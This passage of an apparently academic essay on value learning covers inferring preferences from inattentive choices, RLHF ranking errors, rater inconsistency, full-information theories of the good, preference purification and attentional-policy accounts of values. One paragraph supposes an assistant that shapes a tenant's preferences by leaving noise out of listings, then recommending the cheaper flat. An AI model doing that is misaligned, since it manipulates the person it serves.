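The experiments also give some hope that a learner can tell inattention from unusual tastes. Banerjee and colleagues took 100 trips by a driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice, and tested whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could explain them as the result of unusual tastes. They gave it the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and vary the driver's randomness and impatience. The fit was still poor. The biased driver crossed two icy patches between the cones about equally often, but the fitted driver mostly crossed the first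 and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A more flexible reward function might have done better, but inattention and unusual tastes can still leave different patterns when a learner sees many situations and has a good model of how people plan.

The method also worked in a more realistic simulator built from recorded traffic, where 80 short trips (about 12 minutes of driving) were enough to recover three biases. But these drivers were simulated too, and they followed the same model the learner used to interpret them. Banerjee and colleagues leave testing the method on people, and inferring rewards and biases together, to future work.

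A value learner cannot use the method directly, because the rewards are what it is trying to find. But it could measure a person's biases where the rewards are known and correct for them elsewhere. Suppose the tenant agrees to choose flats for a colleague who has said that quiet is worth 1,500 euros. If the tenant picks the quieter flat for the colleague only when it costs less than 600 euros extra, the tenant's weight on quiet is 0.4. The learner can then divide the 600 euros the tenant will pay for quiet in their own choices by 0.4 to recover what quiet is worth to them, 1,500 euros. This would work only if the tenant attends to noise equally in both cases, and people might well read listings more or less carefully for someone else.

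### When every majority is right and the ranking is wrong

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually have much thinner data. They have a large number of labels, each recording which of two answers a rater preferred. Xing models the log-odds of a label, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the rater picks the first answer divided by the probability that they pick the second, as

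η + βΔ

Δ is how much better the first answer really is. β is the attention multiplier, which is low when the difference is hard to notice. η is a default that favours one answer regardless of quality, for example because it comes first or has a familiar format. The formula has the same form as the logit rule for rationally inattentive choice. This β can differ between pairs of answers, unlike the β in the usual reward learning formula.

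Most reward learning instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a single score and sets the log-odds of choosing one answer over another equal to the difference between their scores. If β is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the model only stretches or shrinks the scale of the values. Xing shows that the scores can be badly wrong when β varies. Suppose answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and raters have no defaults.

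| Pair | True difference | Attention multiplier | Log-odds for the better answer | Raters who prefer the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

The raters might see the difference between B and C so easily because the two answers have the same layout, which makes C's error stand out, while A's layout is different.

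The majority is right about every pair, but no set of scores can reproduce these numbers. If A is 0.4 above B and B is 2.0 above C, then A should be 2.4 above C, but the raters' log-odds put it only 0.4 above. Fitting the model instead matches the total number of comparisons that each answer wins. If raters compare each pair 100 times, A wins 60 + 60 = 120 comparisons, B wins 40 + 88 = 128, and C wins 40 + 12 = 52. The fitted scores are about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. A language model trained to produce high-scoring answers would therefore learn to prefer B to A, although A is better and most raters chose it over B.

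Collecting more labels in the same proportions would only make the learner more certain of this ranking. Showing raters the pair A and B twice as often as the other pairs would put A back on top, even if nobody's opinion changed. So the learned ranking depends partly on which comparisons the developer collects.

### More labels do not separate value from attention

A better statistical model can't solve the problem by itself. Xing proves that for any scores and any attention multipliers, there are defaults that make them fit the labels perfectly. For example, C could be worth 2, B 1 and A 0, with a multiplier of 1 throughout. This implies log-odds of −1 for A over B, but if the raters also have a default of 1.4 in favour of A, the log-odds are 0.4, as observed. Defaults for the other two pairs can be chosen in the same way.

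If the learner can rule out defaults, every explanation that fits must rank A above B and B above C, because the multiplier cannot be negative. But the learner still doesn't know how much better one answer is than another. A could be worth 2, or it could be worth 100 with correspondingly smaller multipliers for its comparisons. The tenant's assistant has the same problem with quiet. It can tell that the tenant prefers quiet to noise, but to choose between the flats it has to know whether quiet is worth more than 1,000 euros.

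Low attention also makes it expensive to find out which of two answers is better, even when the learner knows β and there are no defaults. To get this right at least 95% of the time, it needs at least

3.24 / (βΔ)²

labels. If Δ is 1 and β is 0.1, it needs at least 324 labels. If β falls to 0.01, it needs at least 32,400. A tenfold fall in attention therefore makes the task about a hundred times as expensive, and at β = 0 no number of labels is enough.

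Developers could make this worse by trying to reduce the number of labels they need. Under the standard model, a label is most informative when raters are evenly split, so a learner that selects which pairs to have labeled may favor those pairs. But if raters are split because they can't see the difference, further labels will be close to random.

### Evidence from Chatbot Arena

Xing looked for inconsistencies like the one between A, B and C in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. After removing ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Xing then measured the share of the variation in the log-odds that no set of scores could reproduce. It was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single score for each model determined the votes. Only 0.8% of the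 simulations produced a share that large.

So a single score does miss something, but only about 0.0034 bits per comparison, and more than half of that was probably sampling noise. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened (p = 0.06). Varying attention could explain the pattern, but so could pooling many people and questions. One model might beat another mostly on programming questions and lose to a third mostly on poems. The votes alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

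Response times might help. Xing also analysed an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference between the bars, but the response time revealed something. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when there was no difference and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Some people were six times as responsive to the difference as others.

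I doubt that this would work as well for hidden flaws in written answers. Both bars were in plain view, so people took longer when they found the comparison hard. A rater who doesn't notice a subtle error in an answer won't hesitate over it, and may quickly choose the answer that reads better. The quick response would then reflect an obvious difference in style, and the error would affect neither the choice nor the response time.

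If better measurements did reveal β and Δ separately, the learner would recover what Xing calls deliberative reward, the evaluation that the principal wants the rater to apply after processing all the relevant information. This definition already settles which preferences to aim at. It treats inattention as a measurement fault, so a tenant who had decided to ignore noise would appear simply as someone with a multiplier of zero. It also refers to what the principal wants, and the principal may be the developer who commissioned the ratings, in which case the target may not be the rater's own preferences.

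### Inconsistent raters

Xing's model assumes that the rater would reach some definite evaluation with enough attention. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether raters always have one. They studied two datasets in which people gave scores out of 100, PRISM for the quality of AI answers and PluriHarms for the harmfulness of requests. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores were at least 15 points apart in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, then gave 0 to a reworded request with the same meaning.

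These inconsistencies did not average out in PluriHarms, as pure noise would over enough raters, because the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of requests. The effect matters most when each item has only a few raters, as is common in this kind of training.

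The new verdicts are not obviously better. Someone who gives nearly everything a score close to 100 will look both strict and consistent, because their scores have little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or downweighting inconsistent raters would improve the resulting reward models. They also note that consistency checks miss people who consistently understand the question differently from everyone else. Such checks miss steady inattention too. If every listing has equally striking photographs, the tenant will value quiet at 600 euros every time and pass any consistency test.

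Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the raters' inconsistencies weren't simply due to a lack of attention, because they also appear among people who passed attention checks and rated clear cases consistently, and because they depend on the wording and type of content. This is good evidence against laziness, but an attention check detects someone who isn't reading, and a person can read every word and still give most weight to whichever consideration the wording brings to mind. For example, one rater scored the same neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

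This rater's ratings fit two descriptions equally well. The rater may have stable views about balance and evasiveness, with only their attention moving between the two. In that case the model with attention weights still applies, and a learner can try to recover those views. Or the rater may have had no view about how the two compare until someone asked, and then formed one from whatever was on their mind. In that case full attention would bring both considerations to mind, but it might not settle how much each should count.

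### Attended preferences also move

A possible argument for aiming at attended preferences is that choices reveal them. The learner needs only the product of value and attention, so it doesn't have to separate the two, decide which raters were biased or guess what anyone would think after hours of study.

But the product changes whenever attention does. With the striking photographs, the tenant will pay up to 600 euros for quiet. If the listing opens with a sentence about noise instead, and this raises the weight to 0.8, the tenant will pay up to 1,200. Flat B costs 1,000 euros more, so the tenant chooses A after seeing the first listing and B after seeing the second. Both choices express the tenant's attended preferences, though the flats are the same and the tenant might make both choices on the same afternoon.

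The learner could average over many listings, but landlords and websites decide how often each kind of listing appears, and the average would depend on that. It could instead predict what the tenant would choose from the next listing. That works while someone else writes the listings, but once the assistant decides what to show the tenant and in what order, it partly determines the preferences it is supposed to serve. It could match them perfectly by leaving the noise out of the listing and then recommending the cheaper flat. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly describe alignment as aiming at a moving target that is partly formed by the act of asking.

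A developer who chooses attended preferences therefore still has to decide which listing counts. The developer can't infer this from the tenant's choices, because the tenant made each one in response to a particular listing.

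## Full attention as a standard for preferences

A value learner can avoid choosing between listings by aiming at full-attention preferences, which give every consideration an attention weight of 1. The tenant with the photographs then values quiet at 1,500 euros whether the listing opens with a sunlit kitchen or a sentence about lorries, so a landlord can't change the target by redesigning the listing. People also judge their own choices this way. Someone who moves in and says "I knew about the road, I just wasn't thinking about it" is comparing the lease they signed with the one they would have signed if they had thought about the road.

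Giving everything a weight of 1 doesn't mean spending equal time on everything. A tenant who gives full weight to both the rent and the colour of the door handles will still care far more about the rent, because the weight only multiplies what each is worth to them. But this standard assumes that an attribute such as quiet has a fixed worth to the tenant, which attention can reveal or hide but not change. Philosophers and economists have found several reasons to doubt this assumption.

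### Full-information accounts of a person's good

Philosophers have long used a similar standard to say what is good for a person. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who held that if people who know two options well prefer one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option does more for their well-being. Henry Sidgwick later linked the good to what a person would desire if they had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. The emotional part matters because a tenant can know that lorries pass at five in the morning with little sense of what it is like to be woken by them.

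Richard Brandt turned the idea into a procedure in 1979. In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at times when they can affect the desire. A desire is rational if it would survive this process. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) retells an example in which a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles should ask himself whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy.

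*Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) quotes Peter Railton's version, in which a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they were fully and vividly informed about their situation and made no errors of reasoning. The extra step of asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want makes this version more sensible than copying the informed self's desires. A fully informed tenant, for example, would have no use for a noise reading but would want the actual tenant to get one.

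The three accounts also differ in how much a person has to know. Murphy (1999) points out that Sidgwick and Railton refer to perfect or full information, while Brandt requires only established facts. A damp problem in B's cellar that no surveyor could yet detect would count against B on Sidgwick's and Railton's accounts but not on Brandt's.

Information alone would correct the tenant who did not check. The tenant with the photographs already has the information, so these accounts apply to that tenant only because they also require the facts to be vivid. That requirement brings them close to a standard of full attention, although they are mostly about information.

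### Why idealise at all?

On these accounts, which philosophers call subjectivist, things are good for people because people would want them, not the other way round. David Enoch asked in 2005 why a subjectivist should idealise desires. As Sobel explains, Enoch compares idealising to changing the battery in a watch. We change the battery because there is a correct time that the watch should match. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, a flat battery could never make the watch wrong. Similarly, if the tenant's desires make flat A better for them, there seems to be no further fact that more attention would help them get right.

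Subjectivists could go back to actual desires, but these give some absurd answers about what is good for people. Someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it may have no desire for it, yet it would still be good for them to try some. Enoch concludes that subjectivists face a dilemma: actual desires fit their theory but give bad answers, and idealised desires give better answers, but only someone who believes in independent values can justify the idealising. He makes an exception for those who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value, as several of the best-known subjectivists do.

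Sobel replies that idealising helps a desire fit its object. For example, a woman may be desperate to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. In a sense she wants the marriage she imagines, not the one she would get. Information brings her desire into line with what the marriage would really be like, which is an ordinary fact, not a fact about value. Sobel compares this to a careful test to find someone's favourite ice cream. The tester has them cleanse their palate between flavours and varies the order, so that each spoonful gives an accurate impression. The tester can do this without any idea which flavour ought to win.

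This answers Enoch, but it supports a weaker standard than full attention to everything. It clearly covers false beliefs. It also partly covers the photographs, because Sobel's accurate understanding includes a sense of what living with the option would be like, and a tenant picturing a sunlit kitchen may have almost no sense of the road outside. But many facts make no difference to that sense, and the tenant can ignore them. Sobel notes that David Lewis asked only for accurate powers of imagination, and Bernard Williams only for the absence of false beliefs.

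Another rationale would require more. If the job of reason is to find out what is true, then a person who forms desires knowing all the facts is more rational than one who knows only some of them. Sobel mentions this argument but sets it aside because it doesn't seem to be what subjectivists have had in mind. The argument would also do little for the tenant with the photographs, who already knew the relevant facts.

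Neither rationale determines how much quiet should count once the tenant has an accurate picture of both flats. Two people could spend a week in each flat, form the same accurate impressions, and still differ in how much they would pay for the quieter one, as subjectivists expect. So Sobel's argument gives an assistant no grounds to overrule someone who knows exactly what the noise is like and has decided not to count it.

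### The same fact in different forms

Velleman objects that a fact can affect people differently depending on how they represent it, and that no single representation is the right one. A tenant might learn about the traffic from a chart of decibel readings, a recording, or a neighbour's description of a typical morning, all of them accurate. The tenant might pay 700 euros for quiet after seeing the chart, 1,500 after hearing the recording and 1,100 after talking to the neighbour. In that case "what the tenant would pay if vividly aware of the noise" doesn't refer to any particular sum. Loeb makes a similar objection to Brandt.

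*Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, a philosophical study of the Humean conception of the self, argues that Brandt's instrumentalism, which proposes repeating the fact, confuses conditioning with reasoning. A tenant who listens to the recording forty times may come to dread lorries, but they will have learned nothing after the first few times. The book also notes that for Brandt a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure to the facts would weaken it. A smoker whose craving no amount of reflection can weaken would therefore have a rational desire to smoke.

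Sobel's argument suggests choosing the representation that gives the most accurate impression of the experience. A recording played at the volume the tenant would hear in bed with the window closed is better than a chart or the same recording played twice as loud. A night in the flat is better still. This seems a good answer for noise, taste, cold and anything else that has a characteristic feel.

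Letting someone experience a fact works less well when the fact can't be directly experienced. Suppose burglars break into one flat in 500 each year on B's street and one in 1,000 on A's. An assistant could tell the tenant that the risk is twice as high on B's street, or that 99.8% of flats there escape burglary, compared with 99.9% on A's. Both statements are true, and neither leaves out anything the other contains. Spending a night there wouldn't help, since almost every night passes without a burglary. The assistant could give the tenant both statements and see whether the choice changes. If it doesn't, Velleman's objection makes no difference in this case. If it does, making the fact vivid was not enough to determine what the tenant prefers.

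### One person and many lives

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with harder choices than choosing a flat, such as between a religious life and a secular one, or between the arts and business. Whichever life someone chooses, they will come to value some of what it contains. To compare the two fairly, a fully informed self would have to know what it is like to live each one, which may require having the convictions of both a believer and an unbeliever.

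Loeb and Sobel have raised the same difficulty. In a 1994 article, Sobel asked how anyone could have an accurate idea of all their possible first kisses. After the first few, the person could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone would. If the person forgot each kiss before the next and regained all the memories at the end, even accurate memories might not feel as the experiences did, because the person remembering them would already have been kissed.

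The problem is much smaller for most choices that people would give to an assistant. The tenant can spend a week in each flat and still be the same person, with much the same tastes. What they learn in the first flat won't prevent them from judging the second. The objection gets stronger the more a choice would change the person who makes it. It is serious for emigrating or having a child, and for a series of small choices that an assistant makes over twenty years.

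Rosati also doubts that we should defer to such a self even if it could exist. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) reports her argument that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, gives one reason why full-information accounts might fail to provide this connection. These accounts identify a person with their current set of motives, but people also ask what kind of person to be, and their ideals can conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies by counting the ideals among the motives. If a tenant is sensitive to noise and wishes they weren't, their informed self would then consider both the sensitivity and the wish.

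That makes the account more faithful to the tenant, but it leaves open how much weight the wish should have against the sensitivity. If the wish has a lot of weight, the informed self might recommend the noisy flat as practice.

Sobel has a more general answer to the worry about deference. Visitors to a town ask residents which restaurants are good, and nobody feels alienated from a dish because a stranger told them they would like it. The advice fits tastes they already have. So does an assistant's warning that the tenant will mind the lorries. This is less true of advice from a self that has lived a hundred lives and recommends something whose appeal the tenant could not understand without living them too.

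### Who chooses the procedure?

Full information has to reach a person in some order, and that order may affect their preferences. A tenant who spends a month on a silent street and then a month on a very tight budget might end up willing to pay 1,800 euros for quiet. If the tight month came first, they might become attached to saving and be willing to pay only 800. The tenant knows the same facts either way, and we have no obvious reason to call either order correct.

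If we let the tenant choose the order, they may have no opinion about it, or a bad one, such as a preference for deciding everything in five minutes. Letting the informed tenant choose instead makes the definition circular, because the order determines which informed tenant we get. Each version would probably approve of the order that produced it. The one who came to love silence will be glad to have gone to the silent street first. But a cult recruit might be just as glad to have been recruited, so approval after the event is weak evidence that a procedure was good. Adding another stage of reflection to check the first raises the same questions again.

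The best reply is to tolerate some vagueness. If B costs 700 euros more than A, both versions of the tenant take B, and if it costs 2,000 more, both take A. The order matters only when the difference is between 800 and 1,800. An assistant could also proceed in small steps, each of which the tenant understands and agrees to beforehand, and stop when further steps no longer change much. The tenant could reasonably trust the result more than a choice made after looking at photographs, although this does not define a perfect procedure.

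Vagueness is only part of the problem. All these procedures assume that the tenant's values already exist and only need to be worked out, but people also make up their minds as they deliberate. A tenant who has all the facts may still have to decide whether to live cheaply and travel or to have a comfortable home, because facts about the flats don't settle that choice. One could add this decision to the procedure, but an assistant that acted on the result would be relying on a decision the actual tenant has not made, even if it predicted that decision correctly. The tenant could also learn what their informed self would choose and reject it.

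### Noise that the tenant stops noticing

Psychologists have a more practical reason to worry about full attention. In 1998, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman compared students in the American Midwest with students in southern California. Both groups were about equally satisfied with their lives, yet both expected someone like themselves to be more satisfied in California. People think about the weather when they compare the two regions, but rarely in daily life. Schkade and Kahneman called this a focusing illusion. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden describe the general pattern in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). When people judge how good their lives are, the weight they give to each aspect can depend on what they are attending to at the time.

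This could easily happen to a tenant whose assistant plays them a recording of traffic. We can write the harm that noise does over a lease as

H = s + f · N · c

where N is the number of evenings the tenant spends in the flat, f is the share of them on which they notice the noise, c is the cost of each evening on which they notice it, and s is any harm that doesn't depend on noticing, such as lighter sleep. Let N be 450, c be 3 euros and s be 150 euros. With the recording playing, the tenant imagines noticing the noise every evening, so f is 1 and they value quiet at 1,500 euros. If they would really notice it on one evening in five, the harm is 150 + 90 × 3 = 420 euros. Flat A saves 1,000 euros and is therefore better for this tenant by 580. The recording has led them to choose B.

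Full attention at the time of choice is therefore different from full attention in later life. A tenant can meet the standard by giving each consideration its full weight when deciding, even if they won't think about noise every evening for fifteen months. An informed tenant would take into account how often they will notice the noise, and Sidgwick's perfect forecast would include it. The tenant with the recording has counted something worth 420 euros as if it were worth 1,500, an attention weight of about 3.6. The model does not allow weights above 1, but real people evidently can overweight what they dwell on.

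The illusion is therefore mainly an objection to a common way of applying the standard, which is to ask someone to think hard about one thing after another. This may never give them the right weights, because each thing seems too important while they are thinking about it. Telling them they will get used to the noise may not help much either if the recording is still playing. An assistant could instead look at how satisfied similar tenants are after a year, as long as nobody mentions noise before asking about their satisfaction. Infante and colleagues warn that reports of happiness are open to the same illusion, so a survey that begins with a question about traffic could recreate it.

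Harms that people don't notice should also count, because later inattention reduces a harm only if the harm depends on attention. The noise makes the tenant's sleep lighter even though they are not awake to notice it, so the 150 euros still belong in the sum. Polluted air can also harm a tenant for years without their noticing it.

The same distinction helps with an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, which Infante and colleagues describe. Workers chose a free snack that would arrive a week later, either just after lunch or in the late afternoon. Whenever the snack was due, they were more likely to choose an unhealthy one if they made the choice in the late afternoon, when most of them were hungrier. A choice made just after lunch is a better guide to how much someone will want a chocolate bar that arrives just after lunch, and a choice made when hungry is a better guide for one that arrives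 in the late afternoon. But this only helps predict how much they will enjoy the chocolate, and doesn't settle how much that enjoyment should count against their health.

### Is there a preference underneath?

Economists who study people's mistakes often judge choices by a standard much like full attention. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who argue that governments and firms should "nudge" people toward better choices, compare people's decisions with what they would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues call the attempt to recover such choices "preference purification". They argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that we have no psychological reason to think such an agent exists.

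Their main example is Joe, a man in a cafeteria who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but no limits on attention, knowledge, reasoning or willpower. SuperReasoner knows exactly how each dish would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but this knowledge may not determine whether health or enjoyment matters more overall. He still feels Joe's inclination toward whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning if he follows it. His choices may therefore depend on the display just as Joe's do. If we insisted that a rational person must rank all the options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking, and we would learn nothing about Joe from it.

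The argument applies directly to full-attention preferences, because paying full attention to health and pleasure doesn't set an exchange rate between them. The example of the two flats stipulated an exchange rate by valuing quiet at 1,500 euros. Bordalo and colleagues do much the same for the unbiased consumer in their model of salience.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff for a given amount of energy makes a mistake. In other cases, neither choice is plainly the mistake. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. It is hard to believe both figures are right, but paying closer attention to the mug would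 not tell us which is wrong.

The statistician Leonard Savage had a similar experience with the Allais problem. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with an 89% chance of $500,000, a 10% chance of $2.5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together these preferences violated his own theory of rational choice. Savage rewrote the gambles as a draw from 100 numbered tickets and saw that, in each pair, 89 of the tickets gave the same prize whichever gamble he took. The other 11 offered the same choice in both pairs, between a sure $500,000 and a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million, so his theory required him to choose the same way both times. He found that he preferred the sure $500,000 and reversed his second preference.

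Attention clearly helped Savage notice a conflict between his preferences. But as Infante and colleagues point out, it didn't determine which preference he should give up. He decided that by considering a third version of the problem, where he felt more confident in his preference. Someone else could have felt more confident about another version and revised the first preference instead.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* states the difficulty more formally. Purification requires assuming that the preferences that matter for welfare do not vary with context. This is hard to justify when people's behaviour does vary with context, so there may be no general way to infer a person's true preferences from inconsistent choices.

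### Hausman's reply

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends a cautious form of purification, replied that it needs no inner agent. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance in general and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. For Hausman, these ordinary facts about Joe show that he cares more about his health and appearance than about sweet things. Economists could also study people's preferences in settings that present the options without bias.

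Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that Joe's regret depends on context too. In front of the mirror, he thinks about his waistline and regrets the cake. But if he could have afforded only the fruit, he might have sat in the cafeteria regretting the fruit. If we asked Joe which of these moments represents him best, his answer might depend on whether he was hungry. They also doubt that researchers can find unbiased settings. We can ask people to choose between two options or to put a price on each. Both methods seem fair, but for some pairs of options they systematically give opposite rankings.

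Whether we can infer what a person really prefers from his conflicting judgments depends largely on how evenly they divide. If Joe regrets the cake at the mirror, at breakfast, at work and in the cafeteria ten minutes after eating it, then one brief moment of wanting it is poor evidence of what matters most to him, and Hausman's inference is reasonable. If Joe's judgments divide evenly between rejecting the cake at the mirror and wanting it in the cafeteria, Infante and colleagues are right that nothing shows which is the real Joe. They conclude that we have no general reason to expect stable underlying preferences, which leaves open how often people have them. An assistant could investigate whether a particular person does by asking on several occasions.

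Infante and colleagues also argue that calling one distribution of attention correct adds nothing to an explanation of why people choose as they do. That is true, but purification is meant to evaluate choices as well as explain them. A psychologist can explain why a clerk added up a bill wrongly without mentioning the right total, but the bill still has a right total. We need a reason to think that weights have a right answer, as sums do. Sobel's argument gives us a reason to think there is a right answer about what the cake and the fruit are like, but not about how Joe should weigh one against the other.

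### Coherence without an inner agent

A later defence of purification relies on structural rationality. A person is structurally rational if their attitudes fit together, however they came to have them. For instance, they do not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and they intend to do whatever they believe is necessary for their ends. Their purified preferences are those of the most similar version of themselves that meets all such requirements. This definition doesn't refer to a hidden process of correct reasoning, so it avoids the objection that psychologists have found no such process.

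The argument implies that Joe is incoherent if he intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires him to choose the fruit, and believes that the choice is up to him, but doesn't intend to choose the fruit. It applies only if he believes that staying healthy requires choosing the fruit. Most people think they can eat a slice of cake and stay healthy, and someone who thinks so can eat it without being incoherent.

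There may also be several equally similar versions. A tenant who would pay 600 euros for quiet after seeing one listing and 1,200 after seeing another would have to settle on one figure to be coherent, but 600, 900 or 1,200 would all meet that requirement.

A more basic problem for a standard of full attention is that steady inattention is coherent and passes any consistency test. If every listing distracts a tenant in the same way, the tenant is incoherent only if they also hold some other attitude that conflicts with their choices, such as a belief that quiet matters more to them than those choices reflect. Structural rationality therefore supports correcting a tenant whose choices change from listing to listing, but a tenant who is always distracted in the same way may need no correction.

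One might also ask why anyone should satisfy a preference that the actual person doesn't have. Defenders can reply that a coherent preference is evidence of what would be good for the person, even if their well-being doesn't consist in satisfying it. Hausman takes this view of preferences in general. On this view, gaps in the ranking are less troubling, because other evidence, such as how well the tenant sleeps, can help fill them. But the view also changes the learner's target from satisfying the tenant's preferences to promoting the tenant's well-being, with preferences as only one source of evidence about it.

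### What full attention can settle

The best-supported part of the standard is that a learner should not hold people to choices they made with a false or faint idea of what they were choosing. If the tenant barely had the road in mind when they chose A, their choice is weak evidence of how much they mind traffic. Sobel's argument justifies this correction, and none of the objections gives a good reason to prefer the photographs. The correction is most precise when the considerations are measured on the same scale, as with energy tariffs, sales taxes or Conlon's coins and boxes, because a euro hidden in a tax is worth the same as a euro on the price tag.

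The demand for a single ranking of everything is much harder to defend. Infante and colleagues summarise a method, proposed by B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, that does not require one. It first discards choices made in conditions that impair people's ability to notice or process information. It then counts one option as better than another only if the person's remaining choices between them agree. If those choices conflict, Bernheim and Rangel accept that there is no answer about which option is better.

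For the tenant, this would mean ignoring the 600 euros they would pay after looking at the photographs, and perhaps also what they would pay while a recording of lorries is still playing. That might leave three better sources. The tenant would pay 900 euros for quiet after a night in each flat, 1,300 after a week, and 1,700 after reading about other tenants' experiences. B is then clearly better if it costs less than 900 euros extra, and A is if B costs more than 1,700 extra. At the actual difference of 1,000 euros, full attention does not determine which flat is better.

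An assistant may have to choose a flat anyway. A doctor faces the same problem when a patient is unconscious and has earlier given inconsistent answers about which treatments they would want. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker devised a method for such cases, which adjusts the answers until they fit the standard theory of choice under risk. Infante and colleagues don't object to this if the doctor regards it as a way of making untidy data usable, which they call regularisation. They object to calling the result the patient's true preference. Similarly, the assistant could settle on 1,300 euros for quiet and choose B, but it should tell the tenant that the figure could reasonably have been 900, in which case A would have been the better flat.

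## When not attending is part of a person's values

Anyone who puts a figure on quiet assumes that the tenant wants it to count. The tenant with the settled policy has decided that it shouldn't, so an assistant that values quiet at the full 1,500 euros is not correcting an oversight.

Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, offers a theory of values that can account for this tenant. Economists usually start from a list of options and look at which one a person picks. Edelman starts earlier, with what the person decided to look for. Someone who makes a witty remark to colleagues had already decided to look for witty things to say, and Edelman thinks this decision reveals more about them than their choice of remark. He calls such a decision an attentional policy. A person viewing flats might have a policy of looking for morning light, or for somewhere friends could sit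 around a table.

Edelman would like to be kind, precise, calm and physically graceful all at once when he speaks, but he can't attend to everything, so each attention policy he adopts leaves less attention for others. Deciding what to look for therefore means ignoring other things, and a low attention weight can result from what someone values.

Edelman counts only constitutive policies as values, not instrumental ones. A driver's policy of watching the road is instrumental, because its purpose is to avoid crashing. A policy of being more honest with friends is constitutive for someone who has come to see honesty as part of a good friendship, even if they have also noticed some benefits. To tell the two kinds apart, he would ask whether the person would drop the policy if they could get its known benefits without it, and whether they would be glad to have a clone carry it out for them. The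 driver would happily let a clone watch the road, but the friend wouldn't send one to be honest on their behalf.

The same questions show that the tenant's policy could be either kind. The tenant resolved to ignore noise after turning down several good flats over traffic. Perhaps they panic at every passing lorry during a viewing, and ignoring noise is the only way they have found to keep panic from determining their choice. Then the policy is instrumental, and they would gladly leave the matter to an assistant that can calmly value quiet at 1,500 euros. Or perhaps they don't want to be someone who arranges their life around small discomforts. Then a calmer assessment of noise wouldn't help, because they don't want noise to affect where they live. Both tenants give quiet a weight of zero and say "I don't consider noise", but when B costs 1,000 euros more than A, the assistant should choose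 B for the one who panics and A for the other.

### From interviews to a moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, turn this theory into a method for deciding what a language model should attend to. They define a value as a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together when making a certain kind of choice. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for catching up with an old friend attends to whether it allows the intimacy they want, which is constitutive, and to whether it is open, which is merely instrumental.

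A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviews each participant. If the participant answers with a slogan, the chatbot asks what good thing the slogan is meant to protect, or about a time when they acted on it, or about someone they admire for living that way. It then writes a "values card", which the participant can edit, with a title, a short summary and a list of what the person attends to. Two people who both say they value honesty may end up with different cards, because one attends to how strong the evidence is for their claims and the other to how a listener might misunderstand what they say.

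To link the cards, GPT-4 then writes short stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and participants judge whether that person became wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other one there, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else. By this definition, ceasing to attend to something can be a sign of learning. Someone who used to check every flat for noise, damp and smells might learn to ask whether they could rest there, and stop going through the list.

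If most participants agree that a move was a gain in wisdom, it becomes a link in what Klingefjord and colleagues call a moral graph. They then rank the cards with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages. A value gets credit for being wiser than another value, and more credit if that other one ranks highly.

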